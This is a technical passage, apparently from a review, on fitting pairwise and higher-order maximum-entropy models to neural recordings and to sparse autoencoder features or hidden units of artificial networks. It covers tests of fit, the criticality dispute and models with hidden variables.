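The computation in each pass grows in proportion to the number of samples, and sparse data reduce it. For a full dictionary of 32,768 features, each prediction requires summing only the couplings to the 64 or so active features, so predicting all the features on one token takes about two million additions. Storing the 537 million couplings is inconvenient but feasible. Estimating them well is much harder because most pairs of features are rarely active together, and the absolute-value penalty is almost unavoidable at this size.

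When two features are near-duplicates, the penalty tends to give one of them the whole coupling to a third feature and the other none, and which one gets it can change with the sample. A coupling may also be zero in a penalised fit only because there were too few data to outweigh the penalty.

When the data contain higher-order interactions, a model fitted by pseudo-likelihood generally doesn't match the measured means and pair averages, so it is not strictly the maximum-entropy model. To check for this mismatch, one can draw samples from the fitted model and compare their averages with the data. For cortical recordings the difference seems to be small, since Olsen and colleagues reached the same conclusions with pseudo-likelihood and with Boltzmann learning.

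### Choosing a few correlations

A thousand units have half a million pairs, which may be more than the number of independent samples. One can fit a few well-chosen pairs exactly instead of fitting all of them under a penalty. A maximum-entropy model's divergence from the data equals the model's entropy minus the data's entropy, whichever averages the model matches. The data's entropy is fixed, so the best set of correlations is the one whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy, which is the minimax entropy principle. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, propose a greedy procedure that adds the correlation that lowers the entropy most, refits the model, and repeats. This may miss the best set, but there are too many sets to try them all.

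For trees, Lynn and colleagues solve the problem exactly. The entropy reduction for a tree is the sum of the mutual information across its links. Their algorithm starts from one unit and repeatedly adds the unit that shares the most information with any unit already in the tree. The formula from the start of this section then gives every coupling. In the example with A, B and C, the links to C carry 0.090 bits each and the link between A and B carries 0.021 bits, so the algorithm keeps the two links to C and correctly drops the third.

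Lynn and colleagues applied this to 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running through a virtual environment. The recording lasted 39 minutes and gave about 70,000 samples, not all independent. Most pairs shared almost no information, but a few shared orders of magnitude more than the average. The best tree used 0.1% of the pairs and reduced the entropy by 26.2 bits, which is 14.4% of the independent entropy and over 50 times the reduction from a random tree. Moments when 50 or more neurons were active together occurred about a hundred times more often than they would if the neurons were independent, and the tree predicted most of this excess.

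The 14.4% is a share of the independent entropy, not of the multi-information, which nobody can measure for 1,485 neurons. So the result shows that a few correlations carry a lot of information, but not how much dependence the tree leaves out. The tree does leave some out, because it underestimates the weak and negative correlations found in most pairs.

Allowing loops improves the fit somewhat. Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, attached each new neuron to two earlier ones instead of one, which is about as far as exact calculation can go. In 45 recordings of roughly 10,000 neurons from the mouse visual system, these networks captured more information than the best trees and reduced the entropy by 10.9%, compared with 0.5% for random networks of the same type.

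Among rarely active features, the method favors pairs that coincide over pairs that exclude each other, which matters for interpreting a network. Two features that are each on for one token in 512 and always coincide share 0.02 bits of information. If they never coincide, they share about 0.000006 bits, over 3,000 times less. A procedure that ranks pairs by information will therefore almost never select a pair because its members exclude each other, even if their coupling is strongly negative. Nearly all the couplings in the hippocampal tree were positive. A missing link also doesn't imply a zero coupling. Carcamo and colleagues give an example with three units and couplings of 3, −2 and 1, in which keeping only the two strongest reproduces the true entropy almost exactly.

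### Testing the fit

The model has to be tested on statistics other than the means and pair averages, because the fit forces those to match the data.

The most complete test is the ratio $I_2/I_N$, the share of all dependence that pairs capture. The numerator requires the entropy of the fitted model, which is

$$S_2 = \ln Z - \sum_i h_i m_i - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} c_{ij}.$$

In the 0/1 convention, the pattern with every unit off has probability 1/Z, so the share of silent patterns among Monte Carlo samples gives an estimate of Z as long as such patterns aren't too rare. The denominator requires the true entropy of the data, and estimating that entropy is the main difficulty for large groups.

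Even when the ratio is computed exactly, it can be high while the model misses all the dependence within some group of units. For example, a population could consist of nine pairs of identical random bits and, independent of these, three units in which the third is the exclusive-or of the other two. The pairs contribute nine bits of multi-information, all of it pairwise, and the trio contributes one bit, none of it pairwise. The ratio is 90%, the same as for ten retinal cells, although the model captures none of the dependence within the trio. A group of SAE features with several near-duplicates could have an equally high ratio for the same reason.

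The ratio can also change because the independent model fits better or worse. Olsen and colleagues found that the pairwise model scored better in rat visual cortex with the lights on than off, mainly because the independent model described activity better in the dark than in the light.

A more direct test for higher-order structure compares triplets. For every three units, the researcher computes

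$$C_{ijk} = \langle (s_i - m_i)(s_j - m_j)(s_k - m_k)\rangle$$

in the data and in samples from the model. The fit never used these numbers, so agreement is real evidence. Carcamo and Lynn found agreement within experimental error for triplets whose three pair correlations their model included. But the test can miss interactions among four or more units. If a fourth unit is on exactly when an odd number of three random bits are on, any three of the four units are independent, and the pairwise model predicts every triplet correctly while missing a full bit of dependence. With sparse features the triplets are also hard to measure, since three independent features of average frequency coincide once in 134 million tokens.

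The distribution of the number of active units, K, is easier to measure. It shows whether the model produces enough moments of widespread activity or silence, which is often where an independent model fails most visibly, but not whether the right units are active. The hippocampal tree, for example, reproduced this distribution quite well while getting most of the weak correlations wrong. The upper tail is the informative part, because even the independent model comes close to the truth when only a small fraction of units is active, as Roudi, Aurell and Hertz show. For a whole TopK dictionary, K never varies, so reproducing its distribution shows only that the fit has recovered the TopK rule.

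Held-out likelihood is the average log-probability that the fitted model assigns to patterns left out of the fit. It is the best protection against overfitting, since a model that has fitted noise will do worse on new data. With unlimited data, the gain over the independent model would be exactly $I_2$. With M independent samples and no penalty, the gain shrinks by about the number of couplings divided by 2M, which is about 0.025 nats per pattern for 100 units and 100,000 samples. Held-out likelihood is good for comparing models but doesn't show how much structure they all miss. Computing it requires Z, but the held-out accuracy of the separate regressions is a workable substitute.

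### Why small groups nearly always fit

The early success with ten retinal cells suggested that pairwise models might describe whole populations. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argue that most such results could not have supported that hope. Let δ be the average probability that a unit is on in a sample, so that Nδ is the expected number of active units in the group. When Nδ is far below one,

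$$S_1 - S_N \approx g_{\text{ind}}\,N(N-1)\,\delta^2, \qquad S_2 - S_N \approx g_{\text{pair}}\,N(N-1)(N-2)\,\delta^3,$$

where the two constants depend on the correlations but not on N. The share of dependence that the pairwise model misses is therefore

$$1 - \frac{I_2}{I_N} \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}\,(N-2)\,\delta.$$

The powers of δ arise because the independent model goes wrong when two units are on together, while the pairwise model goes wrong only when three are. If even one active unit is unusual, three at once are so rare that the pairwise model makes almost no error. The missing share is then small whatever the larger population is like. It also grows linearly with N, so a researcher who sees a slow linear decline in the captured share still cannot infer anything about large groups. Simulations of populations with built-in three-way interactions confirmed the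 formulas.

Each salamander cell fired in 0.6% to 9% of windows, so a group of ten had on average between 0.06 and 0.9 cells active per window. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham conclude that most neural data sets up to then were too small for a good fit to be informative. They also reject the extrapolation that put the limit of the retina's weak-correlation regime at about 200 cells. If multi-information kept growing as $N^2$ up to that point, the joint entropy would start to fall at about 100 cells, but adding a cell can never lower the joint entropy.

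This argument doesn't entirely undermine the retinal results. The formulas assume that interactions are small corrections to independence, but Tkačik, Marre and colleagues report that interactions are already too strong for this in groups as small as ten salamander cells. Still, a good fit at ten cells is clearly weak evidence that the model will fit a hundred.

The warning is much stronger for SAE features. Ten features drawn at random from a dictionary of 32,768, with 64 active per token, have an average of 10/512, or about 0.02, active at once. If they are roughly independent, three or more are active together on about one token in a million. The formula then predicts, assuming its two constants are similar in size, that pairs capture about 98% of the dependence whatever the language model is computing, so a good fit to such a group is uninformative. A random group would need more than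 512 features to have more than one active on average. Enlarging the dictionary while keeping 64 features active lowers δ and makes groups of any fixed size look more pairwise, much as shorter time windows do for neurons. Attention heads split at their median are at the other extreme, since an average of five in every ten are on at a time.

A bad fit to a small group, on the other hand, would be informative. The formulas rely on moderate constants, but the constants grow when units are active together far more often than chance predicts. Suppose three features are each on for one token in 512, but on every token either none of them is on or exactly two are. The expected number active per token is only 0.006, yet pairs capture just 58% of the multi-information. The pairwise model can't distinguish "exactly two" from a mixture of "all three" and "only one". Random groups will seldom contain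 such a trio, but a researcher who selects related features might find one.

### Larger populations in the cortex

Olsen and colleagues tested pairwise models on recordings from the visual, auditory, somatosensory and motor cortices of freely moving rats. Their main data set has 495 neurons and about 450,000 windows of 20 milliseconds. They drew random neuron groups of different sizes and compared the fits using three of the tests above: the share of dependence captured, the triplets, and the number of active neurons.

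The pairwise model was excellent for groups of fewer than 20 neurons. The share it captured first fell linearly with group size, as the small-population formula predicts, and then fell further. Higher firing rates and longer windows also worsened the fit, but even with quiet neurons or short windows, the model fit large groups less well than small ones. The pattern held in all four areas.

The pairwise model still predicted triplets and the number of active neurons well in groups where the share of dependence it captured had already dropped. A study that reports only those two tests may therefore make the model look better than it is. This matters for artificial networks because those are the tests that can still be computed when N is large.

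The fits also became harder to sample. As the groups grew to 490 neurons, the standard deviation of the couplings rose to about ten times their mean. By analogy with a well-studied model of disordered magnets, this brings the fitted model closer to a regime where a sampler can get stuck in one of many semi-stable patterns, though none of the fits had reached that regime.

### Billions of tokens

Neuroscientists' data are limited by the length of their recordings. The mouse hippocampus recording gave about 70,000 samples and the main rat data set about 450,000, not all of them independent. A researcher can run a language model on a billion tokens, in which an average pair of SAE features would coincide by chance about 3,800 times and an average triplet about seven times. Even allowing for the dependence between neighbouring tokens, that is enough data to measure most pair averages well and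 to test many triplets that coincide more often than chance.

Entropy is harder to estimate. The simplest method uses each pattern's observed frequency as its probability. With M samples, the resulting estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 M$, which is about 30 bits for a billion tokens. Suppose 100 hidden units are each on half the time and have a true joint entropy of 80 bits. Their multi-information is 20 bits, but this method would estimate it at 70 or more. If pairwise correlations accounted for 18 of the 20 bits, their estimated share would be at most 26% instead of 90%. Better estimators reduce this bias, but they have to make assumptions about the patterns that never occurred in the sample.

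Entropy is easier to estimate by counting when features are sparse, because each feature contributes only about 0.02 bits. A group of 512 such features has one active on average and at most about 10 bits of entropy, which is low enough to estimate from a billion tokens. But if the features are nearly independent, about 2% of tokens have four or more active, and those patterns almost never repeat. Counting would then underestimate the entropy by around 0.2 bits, which could be as large as the entire higher-order contribution being measured.

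## Where couplings come from when units have no noise

A fitted coupling between two neurons may reflect a shared stimulus, a synapse or random fluctuations that reach both cells. A trained artificial network has no such fluctuations. Many networks use dropout during training, which switches units off at random, but without dropout the same input always produces the same activations. A language model may choose its next word at random, but its activations for any given text don't vary.

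### All the randomness is in the inputs

Let $f(x)$ be the on/off pattern that input x produces. The probability of a pattern is then the total frequency of the inputs that produce it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{x:\, f(x) = s} P(x).$$

The weights and thresholds determine f, and the input distribution determines P(x). For a given x, each unit is on with probability 0 or 1, so the units are independent given x. All dependence among them therefore comes from the input distribution, as transformed by the weights.

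Unlike the units of a deterministic network, the cells of a retina won't fire in exactly the same time windows when the same film clip is shown twice. Two cells may deviate from their usual responses together, which neuroscientists call noise correlation and measure by repeating the stimulus. The salamander recording that Tkačik and colleagues analysed in 2009 consists of 145 showings of a 26-second clip. Pairing one cell's response to one showing with another cell's response to a different showing removes the noise correlation but keeps the correlation that the clip causes. In a deterministic network this shuffling changes nothing, because the units respond identically to every showing.

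Something like noise correlation reappears if the researcher holds only part of the input constant. For example, two features of a language model may vary together across many occurrences of the word "bank", but this shared variation comes from the preceding text, which differs each time.

Without noise, the joint entropy of a group of hidden units equals the information the group carries about the input. Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2012), in *Input nonlinearities can shape beyond-pairwise correlations*, compute the information a population carries about its stimulus as the entropy of its responses minus the average entropy that remains when the stimulus is known. For a deterministic network the second term is zero, so a group of hidden units with a joint entropy of 20 bits carries 20 bits about the input.

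Many patterns may also be impossible. If ten units each apply a threshold to a weighted sum of the same two inputs, they divide the input plane with ten lines. These lines make at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 patterns can never occur. A pairwise model with finite parameters gives every pattern a nonzero probability, so it can only approximate the distribution of patterns in such a group. Real layers usually have many more than two inputs, which makes this restriction weaker.

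### A coupling is not a weight

Two units in the same feedforward layer can have a strong coupling although no connection joins them. Take two units that are on when their weighted sums are positive, and let the inputs be independent Gaussian variables with equal variance and mean zero. The correlation between the two sums is then the cosine of the angle between the units' weight vectors. If that angle is 60 degrees, the correlation is 0.5, both units are on for a third of inputs, and each is on alone for a sixth. The coupling is

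$$J = \ln\frac{(1/3)(1/3)}{(1/6)(1/6)} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The coupling depends on the angle between the two units' weight vectors, so many different sets of weights give the same value. It also depends on the inputs, because the covariance of the units' weighted sums is, in general, $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If unit A reads only the left half of an image and unit B only the right half, their weight vectors are perpendicular, but they will still have a coupling if the two halves tend to be bright together.

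### Two circuits on fair bits

The relation between computation and couplings is easier to see in logical circuits. Let a and b be independent bits, each on half the time, and record them together with a third unit c.

| a | b | c = a AND b | c = a XOR b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

One ReLU unit, c, can compute the AND of a and b as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Schneidman, Still and colleagues found that pairwise correlations account for all 0.811 bits of the multi-information. Unit c is on only when a and b are both on, and a and b are on together exactly as often as c is on, so only the four patterns in the table can occur.

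The pairwise model reaches this distribution only in a limit:

$$P(a,b,c) \propto \exp\big[-\beta\,(ab - 2ac - 2bc + 3c)\big], \qquad \beta \to \infty.$$

The expression in round brackets is zero for the four possible patterns and at least one for the others. At β = 5, the impossible patterns still have a total probability of 0.5%. The couplings between c and its inputs are 2β, and the coupling between a and b is −β, so all three grow without limit as β increases. The weights in the circuit are both 1. A fitting program would return large finite couplings whose size depends mainly on its regularization penalty or on when it stopped.

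The coupling between a and b is perhaps the most surprising, since they are independent and have no connection. It is strongly negative because the recording includes c, and when c is off and a is on, b must be off. Without c, the coupling would be zero. Although adding a common cause to a fit can remove a spurious coupling between two units, adding a common effect can create one.

With XOR, pairwise statistics capture none of the one bit of multi-information, so the fitted couplings are all zero. The pairwise model assigns equal probability to all eight patterns, although half of them never occur. It misses the dependence completely only when the input bits are fair. At other input frequencies, the pair averages generally reflect some of the dependence.

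It also depends on which units the researcher records. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR from a and b, so a network needs at least one intermediate unit. One solution is

$$a \text{ XOR } b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),$$

in which the second ReLU is the AND unit from before. If the recording includes that unit as well as a, b and the output, the multi-information rises to 1.811 bits and pairs capture all of it. The AND unit is never on together with the output, and this fact, combined with the other averages, leaves only the four correct patterns. So the three-way interaction among a, b and the XOR output appears only because the recording omits a unit that the network used. In an artificial network the researcher can go back and record it, which is rarely possible in a brain.

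AND is not always purely pairwise either. If c is on only when three independent fair bits are all on, the multi-information is 0.544 bits, and pairs capture about 87% of it. Replacing the sharp threshold with a logistic function of the weighted input sum u shows where the rest comes from. The log-probability of a full pattern then contains the term $-\ln(1 + e^u)$, which is a curved function of u. With two inputs, this curvature can produce only a product of the two, but with three it also produces a product of all three.

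Zylberberg and Shea-Brown derive a simpler rule for networks with symmetric connections. Suppose unit i receives input $J_{ij} + J_{ik} + \gamma_{ijk}$ when j and k are both active. If inputs add linearly, γ is zero and the model has only pairwise interactions. γ is positive if two active units together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they have less. A feedforward network doesn't have symmetric connections, so three-input AND can have a higher-order interaction even though its inputs add linearly before the threshold.

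In their simulations, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown also looked for the interactions that let ten model neurons carry the most information. Triplet interactions gave no benefit for Gaussian stimuli but improved the encoding of pixel brightness in natural images by 5–10%. They attribute the difference to skew, since pixel brightness has a long tail on one side. Training might therefore favour higher-order interactions on only some inputs, although they did not test trained networks in these simulations.

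### Thresholds on a shared Gaussian input

Higher-order interactions can also arise without any logical computation. One example is the thresholded Gaussian model, which *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* credits to Amari and colleagues (2003). The inputs to its units have only pairwise correlations, because means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but thresholding the inputs produces on/off patterns with higher-order interactions.

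If every pair of inputs has the same correlation λ, the input to each unit is the sum of a shared Gaussian variable z and a private one. Given z, the units are independent and each is on with some probability p(z). A particular pattern with K of N units on therefore has probability

$$P(s) = \int \phi(z)\, p(z)^K\, [1 - p(z)]^{N-K}\, dz,$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. In a pairwise model of identical units, the logarithm of P(s) must be a quadratic function of K. The logarithm of this integral generally is not.

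A similar model shows the difference in numbers. Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*, simulated a retina and described its activity with a shared firing probability that varies from moment to moment according to a beta distribution. The fitted parameters were 0.38 and 12.35, which correspond to an average firing probability of 0.03. If k of 99 cells are on, the log-odds that the hundredth is also on are

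$$\ln\frac{0.38 + k}{111.35 - k}.$$

The first active cell raises the log-odds by 1.30, the second by 0.55 and the eleventh by only 0.10. In a pairwise model of identical cells, each active cell would raise the log-odds by the same J. The first active cell is strong evidence that the shared firing probability is currently high, but the eleventh adds little to the evidence from the other ten.

How much this matters depends on the size of the group, the strength of the correlations and the threshold. In *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, Macke, Opper and Bethge calculated the share of multi-information that pairs capture when each neuron is on 10% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The share is 98.7% for five neurons and falls to 57% for very large populations. For five neurons, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the higher-order part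 about ten times larger, though it remains small.

The threshold matters because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric about its mean. If every unit is on exactly half the time, each pattern is as likely as its opposite, in which every unit's state is flipped. Three units recorded on their own then have no three-way interaction, so only groups of four or more can deviate from the pairwise model. Macke, Opper and Bethge find that the pairwise and thresholded Gaussian models remain close in large populations when units are on about half the time, but not necessarily otherwise. Splitting activations at their median may therefore make a layer look more pairwise than a higher threshold would.

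The effect also appears in less simplified neuron models. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) reports strong higher-order correlations in simulated neurons that accumulate input over time and fire when it reaches a threshold, with population statistics close to those of the thresholded Gaussian model. In an artificial layer, both the shared and the private parts of each unit's input are functions of x, so what looks like private noise also comes from variation in x.

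### Signs of a critical state

Shared inputs also bear on a long dispute about fitted maximum-entropy models. Some physicists have argued that neural populations operate near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour where fluctuations become unusually large. A magnet has one at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation. To look for a critical point in a model fitted to data, researchers introduce an artificial temperature T:

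$$P_T(s) \propto P(s)^{1/T}, \qquad c(T) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\ln P_T(s)\big].$$

Setting T = 1 gives the fitted model. The specific heat c(T), or heat capacity per unit, measures how widely the log-probabilities of patterns vary. In an ordinary physical system it approaches a constant as N grows, but at a critical point it may keep growing.

In *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014) calculated the specific heat from models of up to 120 salamander retinal cells. The models matched the means, the pair averages and the distribution of the number of active cells. As the groups grew, the peak in the specific heat became higher and moved towards T = 1. The researchers also found that patterns ten times less probable were about ten times more numerous, over a range of roughly $10^{10}$ in probability for 120 cells.

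This balance is equivalent to Zipf's law, under which a pattern's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Words in a language roughly follow this law. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) calls it "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality".

A shared variable can produce both results if it makes the fraction r of units that are on vary smoothly over a wide range. The number of patterns with a fraction r on is about $e^{N H(r)}$, where $H(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. If different values of r have similar total probabilities, each pattern has a probability of about $e^{-N H(r)}$. Less probable patterns are then more numerous by the same factor, which gives Zipf's law. The log-probabilities vary over a range proportional to N, so their variance grows as $N^2$ and the specific heat grows as N.

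At any other temperature, the total probability of the patterns with a given r is proportional to $e^{N H(r)(1 - 1/T)}$. One value of r comes to dominate as N increases, and the growth stops. The peak therefore moves to T = 1, even though nobody has tuned the population to a special state.

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta derived this result for a broad class of models in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013). With 100 identical units that were independent given the shared variable, Zipf's law held closely when that variable's standard deviation was between 1 and 100. It failed at 0.1, where the variable hardly changed the units' activity.

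Nonnenmacher and colleagues then repeated the retinal analysis on their simulation. It had 316 cells with overlapping receptive fields (the regions of the image to which each cell responds) and shared noise, but no connections between cells. They fitted the same kind of maximum-entropy model as Tkačik and colleagues. The specific heat again grew with the size of the group, and its peak moved towards T = 1. The height of the peak depended on the stimulus in the same order as in the real retina:

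| Stimulus | Peak in the retina (100 cells) | Peak in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Natural images | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Whole screen flickering | 2.4 | 3.09 |

They also found that the effect depends partly on how researchers choose groups of cells. If researchers draw cells at random from a fixed recording, the average correlation is the same in small and large groups, so the specific heat keeps growing with group size. If they add neighbouring cells instead, and correlations fall to zero with distance, the average correlation declines and the growth slows.

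For weakly correlated identical units with mean μ and correlation ρ, Nonnenmacher and colleagues give the specific heat at T = 1, divided by N, as approximately

$$\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)\left(\ln\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

This is zero at μ = 1/2. Splitting hidden units at their medians could therefore remove most of the apparent criticality that we would see in the same activations with a higher threshold. A result that depends this much on the researcher's choice of threshold is hard to interpret as a property of the network.

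A shared variable does not always produce Zipf's law. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) describes neurons that each respond most strongly to one position on a ring. As the position changes, different neurons become active, but the total level of activity stays about the same, and Zipf's law does not appear. Shared variables also do not explain every case of the law. It holds among antibody sequences of equal length, even though length is the obvious candidate for the shared variable.

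In defence of criticality, Tkačik and colleagues argued that the signatures were not "inherited from the stimulus", because they also appeared with checkerboards, which have no long-range correlations. But overlapping receptive fields and random selection of cells were enough to reproduce the result in the simulation, which largely counters this argument. Tkačik and colleagues also reported that making the correlations stronger or weaker, with firing rates held constant, would move the population away from the critical state. But that test rescales the interactions in a fitted model. When Nonnenmacher and colleagues instead varied the strength of shared fluctuations, the peak approached T = 1 at every strength they tried.

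Another argument comes from *Universal organization of resting brain activity at the thermodynamic critical point*, in which Yu, Yang and colleagues report that cortical activity in monkeys and humans also lies near a critical point at rest, without a stimulus. This rules out an external stimulus as the cause but not a shared internal one, such as slow changes in how excitable the whole cortex is. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* also cites neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity whose sizes and durations follow power laws. Avalanches are evidence about how activity spreads over time, which the specific heat of single-moment patterns does not measure.

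The most persuasive reply is that the source of the correlations may not matter to the brain. Tkačik and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that the brain receives only the patterns, while an outside observer can repeat a stimulus and separate its effects from those of the network. Schwab and colleagues concede that a population must respond sensitively to the shared variable for Zipf's law to appear at moderate N, so the law may indicate that the population has adapted to its inputs. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the population is tuned to a critical point.

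Zipf's law may be poor evidence for some kinds of criticality. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) finds that a simple Ising model at its critical temperature fluctuates too little to produce an observable Zipf's law.

In a deterministic artificial network, any shared variable must be a property of the input. If code activates more features than prose, for example, a mixture of the two could raise the specific heat. Aitchison and colleagues suggest testing for such a variable by holding it constant and seeing whether Zipf's law disappears. They did this with the responses of 30 mouse retinal cells to flashes of light, using a model in which the cells fired independently at any given time after the flash. Samples from all times together followed Zipf's law, while samples from a single 100-millisecond interval followed it less closely or not at all.

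## Models and measures that go beyond pairs

Units that respond to the same property of the input can have interactions of every order. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a dataset come from source code. On those tokens, each of three sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and on all other tokens all three are off. Each feature is then on for 5% of tokens, and each pair is on together for 2.5%. A pairwise model that matches these averages captures 88% of the multi-information, but it predicts that all three features are on together for about 2% of tokens instead of the true 1.25%.

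Researchers have several ways to supply the missing structure, and they differ mainly in how many parameters they need.

### Explicit triplet terms

The most direct extension gives every group of three units its own parameter:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_{i<j<k} J_{ijk}s_is_js_k\Big).$$

Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, writes the triplet interaction as a ratio of pattern probabilities:

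$$J_{ijk} = \ln\frac{p(111)\,p(100)\,p(010)\,p(001)}{p(110)\,p(101)\,p(011)\,p(000)},$$

where every other unit in the model is off. For the code features, each of the seven patterns with something on has a probability of 1.25%, and the all-off pattern has 91.25%. The triplet interaction is therefore $\ln(1.25/91.25) \approx -4.29$, and each pair coupling is +4.29. A single active feature already proves that the token is code, so a second one says nothing more about the third. The negative triplet term cancels the extra push that the second feature's coupling would otherwise give.

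A hundred units have 161,700 triplets, compared with 5,050 parameters in the pairwise model. Many of these triplets are hard to measure. Three independent SAE features of average frequency would be active together, on average, only about seven times in a billion tokens. Even if all the other probabilities were known exactly, the estimate of their three-way interaction would have an error of about 0.4.

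The requirement that all other units be off is also hard to meet. With a hundred attention heads split at their medians, such patterns almost never occur, and in a full TopK dictionary they cannot occur. Jansma shows that it is enough to condition on each unit's Markov blanket, the smallest set of other units whose values make it independent of the rest. Leaving a unit out of the blanket biases the estimate.

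There may also be no good reason to stop at three-way interactions. With ten code features instead of three, the model has 1,013 interactions among two or more features. All have the same magnitude, 9.1, and their signs alternate with the number of features involved. Yet two numbers, the 10% and the 1/2, describe the whole distribution.

### Counting the active units

The K-pairwise model adds one function of the number of active units, K:

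$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + V(K)\Big), \qquad K = \sum_i s_i.$$

The function V is chosen so that the model reproduces the whole distribution of K. It has N + 1 values, but Z, the fields and the couplings can absorb any constant, linear or quadratic part, which leaves N − 2 new parameters, or 98 for a hundred units. The model describes any number of code features exactly, because the probability of a pattern depends only on how many features are on. It also handles the TopK rule exactly if V is minus infinity except at K = k.

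In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), the preprint of their 2014 study, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues fitted this model to groups of up to 120 salamander retinal cells. They recorded the cells' responses to 297 showings of a 19-second film of fish and water plants, which gave about 283,000 patterns. The pairwise model worked well for ten cells. For 40 cells, it missed the rare moments when many fired together, and for 100, its estimate of how often all cells were silent was off by nearly a factor of three.

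The K-pairwise model removes these errors by construction, so triplet correlations are the more informative test. The pairwise model overestimated the positive ones, as it does for the code features, and failed to predict the clearly negative ones. Adding V hardly changed the pair couplings but roughly halved the average error, even though V contains no information about which cells fire together.

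Tkačik and colleagues also found that the triplet error did not grow between 10 and 120 cells, even though the number of triplets per fitted parameter rose from about 2 to 40. They suggest that larger groups include more of the cells whose absence creates apparent higher-order interactions in small groups. This is plausible, since leaving the AND unit out of an XOR circuit creates an apparent higher-order interaction in the same way.

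They fitted the models to 90% of the showings and found that the remaining 10% were about as probable under the models as those used for fitting, which is good evidence against overfitting. But the held-out showings were of the same 19 seconds of film, so the test doesn't show that the parameters would suit another film.

It matters that V matches the whole distribution of K, because the pairwise model already matches the mean and variance of K, which follow from the means and pair averages. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* examines a much smaller model that matches only the mean and variance of the total activity. When fitted to recordings from the retina, the hippocampus and several areas of mouse cortex, this model was in every case close to a point where it switches between a quiet state and a very active one. Real populations do not switch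 in this way. Matching the full distribution of activity along selected projections, which are weighted sums of the neurons' states, gave a good description of more than 1,000 hippocampal neurons.

The weakness of the K-pairwise model is that V treats all units alike. If half the features in a group respond to code and the other half to French, ten active features could be ten from one half or five from each. V is the same in both cases, so the pair couplings have to account for the difference.

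### Hidden variables

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) adds variables that nobody recorded. The literature calls them hidden units, but "hidden variables" avoids confusion with the units of the artificial network. Each hidden variable is on or off and has a weight to every recorded unit. There are no direct couplings between recorded units. If $c_\mu$ is the bias of hidden variable μ and $w_{i\mu}$ its weight to unit i, summing over its two states gives a factor of $1 + \exp(c_\mu + \sum_i w_{i\mu}s_i)$, so

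$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big[\sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_\mu \ln\Big(1 + e^{\,c_\mu + \sum_i w_{i\mu}s_i}\Big)\Big].$$

The logarithm is a curved function of the weighted sum, and its expansion contains products of two, three and more units. For example, a hidden variable with a bias of −4 and a weight of 2 to each of ten units uses eleven parameters to create a coupling of 0.46 for every pair, an interaction of 0.41 for every triplet and one of −0.82 for every group of four. A model with N units and M hidden variables has N + M + NM parameters, or 2,120 for 100 units and 20 hidden variables.

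A semi-restricted Boltzmann machine (sRBM) adds direct couplings between the recorded units to a restricted Boltzmann machine, which brings the total to 7,070 parameters. Neither machine is strictly a maximum-entropy model of the recorded patterns, because nobody can measure the averages that involve hidden variables.

Köster, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Higher-Order Correlations within Cortical Microcolumns*, compared these models on recordings from cat visual cortex. The recordings covered all layers of a small column while the cats watched natural movies. Each model's score was its gain in log-likelihood over the independent model. The models with hidden variables improved on the pairwise model's score by about 10% for the smaller populations and about 28% for 36 neurons. For ten neurons over ten successive time steps, treated as 100 units, the improvement was 45%.

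The hidden variables were also easy to interpret. One connected almost exclusively to neurons in the deep layers, and another linked neurons in the superficial layers. Each influenced ten or more neurons. In the sRBM, most of the positive couplings disappeared because the hidden variables accounted for them, and the remaining couplings were mainly negative.

For the 36 neurons in this cortical column, the pairwise model reproduced the distribution of K well but underestimated the probability of many patterns with three active cells. The missing structure concerned which cells were active together, so a K-pairwise model would have added little. In the retina, by contrast, a single global term corrected much of the pairwise error.

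Köster and colleagues checked whether the movie alone produced the higher-order structure by giving each neuron its own time-varying firing rate, estimated from repeated showings. These rates improved the likelihood more than the network models did, but adding hidden variables still improved it further, and the hidden variables' connections stayed much the same. This check would be useless for a deterministic artificial network, because such rates would predict every unit perfectly.

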